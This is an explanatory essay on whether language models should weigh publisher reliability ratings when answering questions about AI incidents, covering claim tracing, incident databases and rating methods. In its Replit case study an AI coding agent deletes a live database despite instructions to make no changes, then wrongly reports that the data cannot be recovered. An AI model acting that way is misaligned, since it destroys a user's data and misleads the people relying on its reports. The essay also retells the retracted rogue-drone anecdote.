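# Should language models weigh source reliability ratings when reporting on AI incidents?

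## AI incidents, source ratings and the disagreement about using them

Many people now ask language models questions they once typed into a search engine, including questions about AI incidents, such as whether a chatbot handed over someone's account or whether a driverless car blocked an ambulance. The evidence comes from company statements, court filings, news articles, research papers and social media posts, and its quality varies widely. Several organisations publish reliability ratings for publishers, but people disagree about whether a model should consider them when it answers.

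### Four terms

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, uses a similar working definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a scammer who uses a cloned voice to persuade a victim to send money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. This counts as an incident because something outside the system prevented the loss. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count, since a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

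Other bodies define "incident" differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the word only for events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards". A model could therefore truthfully tell one person that the foiled bank scam was an AI incident and tell another that it was not, depending on the definition it used, and better sources would not resolve the difference.

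A claim's provenance is who first stated it, on what evidence, and who passed it on. If a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and ten other sites rewrite the story without doing their own reporting, there are eleven articles but only one independent source.

A source rating is a score or grade that a third party gives a publisher for its general reliability. NewsGuard is the rater that comes up most in arguments about AI. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, its journalists score more than 35,000 sources from 0 to 100 using criteria of journalistic practice. The conservative Washington Free Beacon, for example, has an 80. According to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, a June 2026 Free Beacon article criticizing NewsGuard, the site lost 7.5 points over where it discloses its ownership and 12.5 over how it handles opinion. Neither deduction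 concerns whether any particular story is true. That is typical of a domain-level rating, which applies to a whole website. Claim credibility is a separate concept that refers to how well the evidence supports one statement, whoever published it.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about eighty of every hundred statements it makes at 80% confidence should be true. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says their confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of official scientific or government bodies. On that view, a source's standing should inform an answer but not decide it.

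### How a model answers a question about a recent event

A language model has no information about events after its training ends unless something supplies it. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the model writes from them. Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool* describes this process for Claude. Claude decides when to search based on the prompt, and Anthropic's software runs the search and returns the results. Claude can search several times before writing a reply with cited sources.

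When a model searches before replying, the documents it finds may contradict what it learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier findings that models prefer passages that agree with what they already learned. Its own experiments show that models favour some types of source even when nobody supplies a rating.

The documents may also contradict each other. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted these cases by how a sensible person would handle them. They took 458 questions from existing research collections and gathered web pages on each. Trained annotators then read the pages and labeled how they related to each other.

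| Relation between the documents | Cases | Response that Cattan and colleagues want |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answer directly, with no added doubt |
| They cover different, compatible parts of the answer | 115 | Combine the parts without staging a debate |
| They hold opposing opinions or report contrary findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Use the newest information |
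| At least one is probably false or misleading | 5 | Disregard it and rely on verified information |

A rating is clearly useful only when a source is simply wrong, and the annotators found five such cases. Cattan and colleagues suspect that search engines already keep most bad pages out of the top results. They also chose the questions themselves from general collections, so the counts don't measure how often each type of conflict occurs on the web or in news about AI. Still, unreliable publishers probably don't cause many of the apparent contradictions in incident coverage. If an early article reports 200 affected users and a later one reports 5,000, the model should normally use the later figure, even if the earlier one appeared in a better-rated newspaper.

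Models often failed to respond in the way the conflict called for, but improved substantially when prompted to reason about the type of conflict first. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses the scheme's original classification prompt.

### Three uses of a rating

A system can use ratings to keep low-rated pages from reaching the model. In June 2026, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that answers only from the 12,000 sources the company considers reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated (NewsGuard, 2026). Anthropic lets developers who build on Claude exclude sources by hand, either by restricting searches to a list of domains or by blocking chosen ones.

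Source weighting means keeping a document but giving its statements more or less weight depending on how reliable its source is. Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidance on weighting search results, though it does not mention outside reliability scores there.

The system can also show the rating to the reader and leave the answer unchanged. One product can use ratings in more than one way. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) describes ratings that appeared beside the citations in Microsoft's assistant for people who had installed NewsGuard's browser extension. The same partnership allowed the ratings to inform what Copilot wrote, which a user looking at the scores could easily have missed.

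How a system uses source ratings can change what it reports. Suppose a customer writes on her personal blog that a company's coding agent deleted her database, and a highly rated newspaper prints the company's denial. A system that excludes unrated sites will report only the denial. One that weights sources by rating will include the allegation but favour the company's account. One that only shows ratings will give both accounts, with a high score beside the denial and no score beside the allegation.

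The arguments for one of these uses do not carry over to the others. The best argument for exclusion is that it counters deliberate pollution. NewsGuard reports that disinformation networks seed the web with false material that models then pick up. Excluding the lowest-rated sites helps with that, and the rater only has to be right about the worst sites. Weighting depends far more on the rater's accuracy, because a newspaper scoring 95 must deserve more belief than one scoring 80, by a known amount, on the kind of claim in question. NewsGuard's scores add up points for different practices, so an 80 does not mean an 80% chance that a story is true. Someone could sensibly support a blocklist and oppose weighting. Showing the score depends least on the rater, since readers can discount a rater they distrust, but it does not help readers who never look at the score.

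Critics worry about bias laundering, in which a model presents a rater's slanted judgement as a neutral answer without naming the rater. This is a serious objection to excluding or weighting sources without telling the reader, but a much weaker one to showing a score with the rater's name on it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, argues in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that steering a model's output against users' reasonable expectations may deceive them. It adds that truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent the deception. Its main example is compliance with state AI laws, but weighting sources without telling users could plausibly raise the same issue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, wants the proposal withdrawn,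 partly because it would make a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

### Four positions

NewsGuard is the clearest advocate of using outside ratings. The strongest reason to use them is that a model answering in seconds cannot do its own reporting, while a publisher's record is available before anyone has checked the new claim. NewsGuard's analysts have already compiled such records, and they contact publishers for comment and publish written reasons for each score. The company also reports that leading models repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time in its audits. That figure should be treated with some caution because NewsGuard sells ratings, and it does not show how many of those errors a rating would have prevented.

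The opposite view is that a model should judge each claim and ignore ratings, because a rating describes a publisher and the user asked about an event. Even good newspapers make mistakes, and some true stories first appear on bad websites. The Free Beacon's dispute with NewsGuard illustrates this. NewsGuard had said that the site's article about a voter registration group's work with the health records company Epic was false. It removed the example from its write-up only after the reporter produced web pages that supported the article, and it did not concede a factual error or change the site's score.

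The critics in the Washington Free Beacon article object to the power that source ratings give to the rater. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, asks who gets to decide what is reliable. Neither he nor the other critics in the article explain how a model should check claims without ratings. That is the weak point of their position, because a model often has nothing to check a claim against except other documents.

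A third group considers where information comes from but does not use third-party scores. Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors to consider a source's independence, its closeness to the event, how openly it identifies its own sources, how specific its facts are, and whether the page is stable and accessible. Their list includes no outside scores. The reasoning is that a source's value depends on the claim, which a single score for a whole website cannot reflect. For example, a company's statement is excellent evidence that the company switched a feature off, but poor evidence that the company was not to blame.

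Anthropic's position is similar. It asks Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites but leaves Claude to judge which websites are unreliable. Models are imperfect raters, however. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), whose later version covers nine models from 2024, found that the models' ratings of news sites agreed more closely with each other than with human experts' ratings. An answer written without outside scores still depends on judgements about publishers, and those judgements may be harder to inspect.

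The last position is to show readers the ratings and let them decide, which keeps any dispute over the rater in the open. Anthropic's concern for users' autonomy supports this position, because Claude talks to so many people that a small nudge towards one view could have an outsized effect. Anthropic also tells users to review the sources Claude cites, because the quality of a reply depends on them, but that advice doesn't involve scores. Few people seem to argue for only showing the ratings, and NewsGuard offers scores to readers while also using them to select sources. Showing a score also doesn't change which documents were fetched.

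It is unclear how much of this describes current practice. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard's data. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, said that AI companies do not license its ratings of domestic news sites, and that their only use of its data has been a product covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. His statement seems to conflict with NewsGuard's 2024 account of Copilot.

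The status of the ratings is before the courts. The FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025 and, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker recorded, dropped the demand in April 2026. As a condition of an advertising merger, it also barred the merged company from relying on NewsGuard's ratings, on the ground that they reflect "viewpoints". NewsGuard sued, calling the ratings journalistic judgements that the First Amendment protects (NewsGuard, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* covers an appeals court hearing in October 2026 on what harm the company had suffered. Both sides treat the ratings as somebody's judgement, but a weighting formula would use them as measurements.

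### What is unusual about AI incidents

Most writing about source ratings has political news or health hoaxes in mind. AI incidents differ in ways that matter for all four positions.

The developer often holds the main evidence, such as the logs and the exact version of the model that was running, and this can distort ratings as well as reporting. Skibinski conceded to the Free Beacon that Chinese state media may publish false claims that nobody can prove false, because China controls the information, and NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it. The same can happen to a lesser degree with a private company. If only the developer can see the logs, a newspaper that reprints its denials runs little risk of being proved wrong and having its score lowered.

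First reports also tend to appear on pages that nobody has rated, such as a customer's post or a researcher's blog. Atherton and McGregor accept a firsthand social media post as the basis for a record when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. A score for the platform would not measure the reliability of the person posting. A list of approved sites handles these pages badly because it treats unrated sources the same as sources that raters found unreliable. The models' own knowledge does not supply the missing ratings, since Yang and Menczer found that larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites.

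Finally, few incidents ever get an official finding. The AI Incident Database's editors record allegations without ruling on every factual claim, and they still describe wrongdoing as alleged when a company settles without admitting fault. This makes it hard to show that ratings improve calibration, since measuring calibration requires knowing which claims were true. For many AI incidents, that is never established, and the incidents that a court or regulator does resolve may differ from the rest.

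## Tracing an incident report to its origin

Few AI incidents get an official finding, so a model usually has to answer from what people have said about them. One news story often combines statements from several people who knew different things. The first step is therefore to separate its claims and find out who first made each one.

### Splitting the story into claims

Most incident stories make claims about what happened, what caused it, how much harm it did and who was responsible. One of the new AI Incident Database entries listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) concerns a fatal crash at a Texas home. Its title says only that the Tesla's driver reportedly said driver assistance was on. Police and neighbours could confirm the crash without knowing anything about the software. The driver probably knows whether the system was on, but has a reason to blame it. The car's logs might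 show whether it was on, but they wouldn't show whether the driver or Tesla was at fault.

A model can trace a story like this in four steps:

1. Write each claim as its own sentence and keep the attribution. "The driver said the system was on" is a different claim from "the system was on".
2. Follow each claim back to whoever first stated it. Links help, and so do identical quotations and phrases such as "told Reuters".
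3. Find out how that person knew. They may have watched it happen, read the logs, heard about it from a colleague or guessed.
4. Count the independent origins of each claim, however many articles there are.

Counting separate origins takes some judgement. If two newspapers each interview the same customer about a deleted database, they have independently confirmed that she tells the story, but they still have only one witness to the deletion. A regulator's notice that merely repeats the company's filing doesn't add a second origin. Further articles from the same origin should raise confidence very little.

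At the first step, models are prone to dropping an article's hedging or attribution. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had a language model extract what companies and others reportedly did after AI incidents. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the source articles and judged about 87% of them faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones described the right action but left out the hedging or attribution. When "the company says it fixed the fault" becomes "the company fixed the fault", the reader can no longer tell that the company is the only source of the claim.

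Some stories also include a claim that AI was involved in the first place. Atherton and McGregor warn the database's editors that a detection tool's output may not be enough to call a video AI-generated. Chatbots are poor detectors too. Atherton's list includes a case from March 2026 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly called a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. A post repeating that claim would trace back to a chatbot's error.

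Cause is usually the hardest claim to trace. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Nobody can have witnessed the answer, because the question is about something that did not happen. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unavailable facts, which someone has but has not published, from unattainable ones. A developer may never have logged the relevant output, or someone may have destroyed the log. A customer may also have altered the system in ways the developer cannot see. Even a law that forced companies to report everything they knew would leave these gaps. A model should therefore often be less confident about the cause than about the event, even when both claims come from the same article.

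### What each kind of origin can establish

| Origin | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | What the company admits and what it says it changed | Who was to blame, or harm the company would rather play down |
| Regulator or court document | What the authority found, or that someone made an allegation | The truth of an allegation that nobody has ruled on |
| Research paper | How a system behaved under the test conditions | Harm to anyone outside the test |
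| Named witness | What the person saw or lost | What happened inside the system |
| Anonymous official | That a reporter found someone willing to say it | Anything that depends on how the official knew |
| Social media post | What the poster says happened, sometimes with screenshots | What the poster left out, or who the poster is |

A company that admits its product deleted a customer's data is usually more believable than one that denies it, because the admission goes against its interests. But such admissions are rare in the public record. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found only five official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. In these responses, the companies said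 they intended to learn from the failure but did not explain what they had learned.

More often, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question, often by shifting the blame. When reporters accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-generated articles under fake authors, its publisher replied that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that humans wrote them. The publisher is a good source on whether it received this assurance, but the claim that humans wrote the articles came from the supplier, which had an obvious interest in making it. A company's statement raises further difficulties when the company also built the model answering a user's question about the incident.

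Court documents can mislead because a complaint and a judgment look equally official. They may also sit on the same website, and a rating of that website would give both the same score. The database's editors write "allegedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit but state a court's or regulator's formal finding directly. For example, they used "allegedly" in a recent title about AI hiring tools scoring job applicants in secret, but not in one about a lawyer sanctioned over ChatGPT citation errors the court had identified.

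A research paper may be the best available evidence of a weakness in a system without being evidence of an incident. The AI Incident Database normally files a paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack as an "issue", meaning a potential harm that has not yet occurred. Papers also go out of date quickly, because a company can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. A test of last year's version may not apply to the one involved in an incident.

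Witnesses can support a claim that something happened without establishing its extent. Richards and colleagues describe a case in which students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Some students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private group chats, but police never recovered any, which made it hard to trace their creators. A careful answer would include the witnesses' accounts but not state how many images there were.

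Anonymous officials are harder to count than named witnesses. Two newspapers that each cite "a person familiar with the matter" may have spoken to the same person, and readers can't tell. Unless the reporters say their sources are different people, it is safest to assume that both reports came from the same person.

When the database's editors first build a record, they prefer to base it on a public primary document, then an independent report with clear sourcing, then a local or specialist source with facts nobody else has, and last a firsthand social media post. They avoid derivative rewrites and screenshots that nobody can trace. This order ranks documents by their relation to the event rather than publishers by reputation, so a small local paper that sent a reporter can rank above a famous one that rewrote the story. The preferred report need not be the earliest, so a model looking for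 the origin of a claim may have to search further back than the first report attached to an entry.

### How the incident databases gather and check entries

The major AI incident databases mostly organise other people's reporting, and they vary in how much they check it. A model that searches for an incident will often find an entry in one of them, which can be mistaken for confirmation.

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, which human editors review. The editors treat each article as evidence and attach it to one record for the underlying event, so a second article or a later lawsuit does not create a second incident. They do not rule on every allegation. Under their October 2026 guide, they should revise a record to reflect the uncertainty if later reporting undermines a central part of the story, and they may remove the record from the incident collection if nothing still supports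 the involvement of AI.

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Another model then writes the summary from three articles, which the system picks by the rank of their outlets in each country. The OECD describes this selection as balancing the popularity of outlets with geographical representation, which is not the same as choosing them for reliability. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information. The system writes the summary when it adds the event and collects articles for only four days, so a correction that appears a week later may become a separate event.

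The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also accepts submissions from anyone. Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted an incident to both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database to see how they worked, and report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that both review submissions before publishing them. AIAAIC covers harms and also controversies, such as Adobe training an image model on competitors' images, so an entry there does not necessarily mean that anyone alleged the kind of harm the other databases require. AIAAIC keeps its contributors' details private, which makes it harder to see how much of the collection depends on a few people.

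MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses reports from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. A language model classifies each incident by features such as the type of risk, the severity of the harm and whether it was intentional. MIT says that the model's classifications match expert consensus about as well as two experts' classifications match each other. That supports using the model to sort incidents, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. If a newspaper exaggerated the harm, the tracker's severity score is probably too high too.

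An event can appear in several databases and still have one origin. AIAAIC, for example, is among the largest contributors to the AI Incident Database, with 25 of the 657 incidents Agarwal and Nene counted in May 2024. Popchanovska and colleagues assembled 9,705 entries from these two databases and the OECD monitor, using one article for each entry. They kept duplicates across the three collections, so the total overstates the number of separate incidents by an unknown amount.

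Counting reports instead of incidents can produce a large overcount. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. A model that reported 77 incidents would have overstated the number by a factor of more than twenty, even if every article was accurate.

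### Which incidents reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters:

- The harm occurs and someone can detect it.
- Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- The record reaches a person who reports it.
- The database picks up the report.
- The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

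The biases at these stages multiply. In a hypothetical example, an incident with a 90% chance of passing each filter has about a 53% chance of reaching the database, while one with a 50% chance at each filter has less than a 2% chance.

The incidents most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, with individual victims who speak English and have the resources to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. A report is much less likely when a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

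Richards and colleagues trace much of this bias to the reliance on news. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events, only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all the articles submitted are in English. The researchers also warn against treating the number of reports attached to an incident as a measure of media attention, because a single prolific submitter often adds most of them. One submitter told them they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A model that treated the number of reports as corroboration would partly be measuring how long one person kept searching.

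The same handful of people also influence which events appear. Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70% of the AI Incident Database's incidents. The most common source of articles was the Guardian, followed by the Verge and the New York Times. Atherton's work on Kosovo shows how much one person's interests can matter. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, he searched local coverage, worked backwards, and added a cluster of incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. He cautions that the cluster partly reflects what he chose to research.

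The Kosovo entries illustrate how a lack of press coverage could mislead a model. Before Atherton's search, someone who asked about one of these videos might have found nothing in the international press, and a system that relied on highly rated international outlets could have concluded that the story was dubious. The lack of coverage would have been very weak evidence, because those outlets had probably not looked. It is more informative when many reporters would have noticed the alleged event, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance in the middle of San Francisco.

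The record also has gaps about what happens after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that lawsuits, regulators' orders and public statements make the news, while companies usually keep engineering fixes to themselves. A model that finds no report of a fix should not infer that the company did nothing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that, over time, some take up a growing share, some a shrinking one, and others come and go. A declining share of coverage does not show that a type of harm has become rarer.

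New reporting laws will probably help less than expected. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to various authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and does not require public disclosure. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, has the same limits. In some cases, the best account of an incident will be in a government file that no model can retrieve.

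### The rogue drone that never flew

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference on air combat held in London by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body. He described a drone that had learned to attack its own operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. When told not to kill the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower instead. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* recounts that Hamilton spoke as if this had happened ("We were training it in simulation") and that the talk set off a media frenzy.

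The society published the story in its report of the event, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023). The software developer Simon Willison quoted the key passage on his blog on 1 June (Willison, 2023). The passage as he quoted it mentions "one simulated test" but no programme or date.

Hamilton then withdrew the claim. A user's post on the political site Daily Kos, *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), reproduces the society's 2 June update. In it, Hamilton says he "mis-spoke", that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that "We've never run that experiment". An Air Force spokesperson separately denied that the service had run such a simulation.

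Every outlet that carried the original story was relying on Hamilton's talk. His job made him look like a firsthand source, which was a fair reason to take the claim seriously, but nobody had produced a document or a second witness. Coverage of the correction also overlapped, since Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* and an article on Gizmodo Australia share the same text and rely on a reply that the society gave to the technology site Motherboard. Hamilton was the only person who had claimed that the test took place, so his retraction left no evidence of a test that the Air Force might be covering up.

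A model that followed domain-level ratings would have wrongly treated this story as credible wherever a highly rated outlet carried it, and as more credible as other highly rated outlets picked it up. Those outlets could still deserve their scores, since a colonel really had said these things at a conference. The error happened before any journalist was involved, and ratings of journalistic practice do not measure such errors.

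Reliable outlets may correct their mistakes quickly, which is a reasonable argument for ratings, but a correction only helps a model that retrieves it. Willison added the correction to the same page as the original quotation. A system that had saved the page a day earlier would have kept the false version, and the site's rating would have been the same for both versions. A system that discounted users' blog posts would also have given little weight to the Daily Kos post, which gave the correction in detail.

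A model could have done better on the first day by keeping the attribution. The statement "An Air Force colonel told a conference that a simulated drone attacked its operator" remained true after the retraction.

### The deleted Replit database

The second case began in July 2025 with a customer of Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using Replit to build an application. He posted on X that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then acknowledged on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database. He called this unacceptable and announced safeguards, including separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

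The claims in this story deserve different levels of confidence. The deletion was reported by two sources with different access to the facts and opposed interests, which is about as good as the evidence for an AI incident gets without an official investigation. The evidence on its cause is weaker. Lemkin posted the agent's explanation that it had panicked, but the model generated that text when he asked for a reason, and it may have little to do with what produced the command. The first account of the harm was partly wrong. According to the agent's output, rolling the database back could not restore the data, but Lemkin later found that it could.

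At the start, a domain-level rating would have helped very little, because a score for X would not have covered Lemkin himself. A system restricted to rated news sites would have missed the incident until journalists wrote about it, and would then have treated their articles as the evidence, even though they drew on Lemkin's posts. Later articles were more likely to mention that the data was recoverable, so waiting for them would have had some benefit, but it would also have delayed accepting the main claim, which was true.

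Lemkin's claim deserved to be taken seriously before Replit replied. He used his own name, described something that had happened to his own project and posted screenshots. He was also accusing a company that could check its records and would have wanted to rebut a false story. This didn't prove him right, but it was evidence about this particular claim, and a model could have found it by reading the posts.

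## Choosing a rating scheme and seeing how far raters agree

Once newspapers had picked up the Replit story, a system that used ratings could have looked up scores for many of them. The results would have depended on which rater it used. NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and the Iffy index all rate publishers, but they use different criteria, and a publisher can pass with one and fail with another.

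### How four schemes arrive at a score

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists nine tests. A site gets either all the points for a test or none.

| What the site must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing false or badly misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Report fairly and from good sources | 18 |
| Correct its errors openly | 12.5 |
| Keep news and opinion apart, and disclose any point of view | 12.5 |
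| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Label its advertising | 7.5 |
| Name the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Name its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

One of NewsGuard's journalists assesses a site. At least one senior editor and the co-chief executives then review the report before publication, and the company updates it periodically. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. If it decides a test doesn't apply, the site gets the points anyway, so a site with no advertising still earns the 7.5 points for labelling advertising.

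Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website founded by Dave Van Zandt, has a scale for factual reporting that runs the other way, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). According to its *Methodology*, failed fact checks make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. For the fact-check part, an outlet gets one point for each failed fact check or confirmed case of misinformation in the past five years, up to ten, not counting errors it corrected. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. In the site's worked example, an outlet with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 on the four parts scores 5.45, which counts as "Mixed". The site adopted this formula in January 2025, so any rating it hasn't revisited since then comes from an older method.

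The site also publishes a separate credibility rating, which is easy to confuse with the factual one. It adds up points for factual reporting, political balance, traffic and age. An outlet with "Mixed" factual reporting (1 point) scores 7 if it is politically balanced (3), has high traffic (2) and is more than ten years old (1), and 6 is enough for "High Credibility". A new, small outlet that is just as balanced and has the better factual rating of "Mostly Factual" scores 5, which is only "Medium". To judge accuracy, a system should use the factual score.

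Ad Fontes Media bases its website ratings on scores for individual articles. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* that three analysts, one each from the political left, centre and right, score every article from 0 to 64 for reliability. If their scores are within eight points of each other, the company averages them. If not, the analysts discuss the article, and a second panel takes over if they still can't agree. A website needs at least 15 scored articles, which staff pick mainly for their prominence on the site. Its overall score is an average that gives extra weight to articles scoring below 24, using a formula the company keeps secret. In an earlier edition, Otero, Von Wald and colleagues (2024) reported that the top 50 sources got at least five newly scored articles a month and the top 1,000 at least twelve a year.

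Fifteen articles is a small sample for catching occasional fabrication. If 5% of a site's articles were invented, a random sample of fifteen would have about a 46% chance of including none of them. Ad Fontes enlarges the sample when scores vary widely, but that doesn't help if the first fifteen all look fine.

The Iffy index lists unreliable sites without grading them. According to Iffy.news' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources*, Barrett Golding compiles it from the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having low credibility, so agreement between the two adds no evidence about a site. Before October 2022, Golding used Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting levels instead, so older and newer versions of the list use slightly different criteria.

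### Scoring conduct and scoring accuracy

Most of NewsGuard's points reward conduct, such as publishing corrections and naming owners. There is a good case for this, because no rater can check everything a site publishes, but anyone can see whether it prints corrections, and an outlet that prints them probably has someone looking for mistakes.

But a source can be accurate without following good editorial practice, and NewsGuard's scoring can rank it below one that publishes many falsehoods. A security researcher might run an anonymous blog about failures in AI products. Every post is accurate, but the blog names no owner, editor or writer, mixes findings with commentary, and hasn't printed a correction in the past year. It would lose 42.5 points and score 57.5, which NewsGuard calls unreliable. A site that failed the two most heavily weighted tests, on false content and responsible reporting,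 but passed the other seven would score 60 and count as "Credible with Exceptions". In practice, a site that published many falsehoods would probably also fail on corrections or headlines, and so score below the blog.

Media Bias/Fact Check gives accuracy more weight, but its count of failed fact checks depends partly on how closely fact-checkers watch an outlet. A newsletter about AI may have none because no fact-checker has ever read it, while a big outlet can accumulate many. Science Feedback, a non-profit that reviews scientific claims, uses databases of fact-checked web pages for its *Consensus Credibility Scores*. The BBC appears in them more than 100 times, but it publishes a great deal and sometimes features guests who say false things, so Science Feedback divides its count by a site's traffic. Media Bias/Fact Check's published formula makes no such adjustment, though its rule about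 corrected errors should protect outlets that fix their mistakes.

Ad Fontes comes closest to scoring accuracy, because its analysts check the claims in each article, but its scale also ranks kinds of writing. Original fact reporting scores between 48 and 64, analysis between 32 and 48, and opinion between 24 and 32, while misleading or false articles score below 16. An engineer's correct explanation of why a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance would therefore normally score lower than a short news item reporting that it had stopped, even though someone asking about the cause needs the explanation more.

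Raters can agree more about a site's content than about its conduct. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared NewsGuard's assessments of 31 Italian news sites with those of the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that estimates the risk that a site will carry disinformation. The two agreed on 30 of the 31 sites about whether articles were biased, and on 29 about whether headlines were accurate. They agreed on only 6 about funding disclosures, even though whether a site discloses its funding looks like a plain matter of fact.

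Some of that gap comes from the wording, because the two organisations' funding criteria only partly overlap. Pratelli and Petrocchi, computer scientists who had worked on the Global Disinformation Index's assessment, suggest that the two organisations may have instructed their assessors differently, or that computer scientists and journalists may judge the same site differently. The two teams also looked at the sites at different times. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that conduct is the objective part of a rating and accuracy the subjective part.

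### Six sets of ratings compared

The largest comparison of raters is by Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They gathered six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 websites in all:

- NewsGuard, with 8,178 sites
- a database of 4,767 sites that Jana Lasser and colleagues had compiled from published lists of problematic sites
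- Media Bias/Fact Check, with 3,216
- the Iffy index, with 1,388
- Ad Fontes, with the 283 whose scores were freely available
- 60 sites that eight professional fact-checkers had rated by how much they trusted each one

Lin and colleagues put every set of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, or from 0.32 to 0.90 when comparing only the order in which raters ranked the sites. Each figure covers only the sites that both raters had scored, except those for the Iffy index, where Lin and colleagues also gave a score to every site missing from the list. NewsGuard shared 1,691 sites with Media Bias/Fact Check but only 44 with the fact-checkers.

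The team then tested whether one underlying quality could account for most of the variation in scores. Some raters score more than one thing, so the six sets yielded 16 columns of scores. The first principal component is the weighted mix of those columns that preserves as much as possible of the differences between sites. It captured 68% of the variation, compared with the 100% expected if all 16 columns had been perfectly correlated and about 6% if they had been unrelated. On the resulting scale, Reuters scored highest, at 1.00, and Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, scored lowest, at 0.00.

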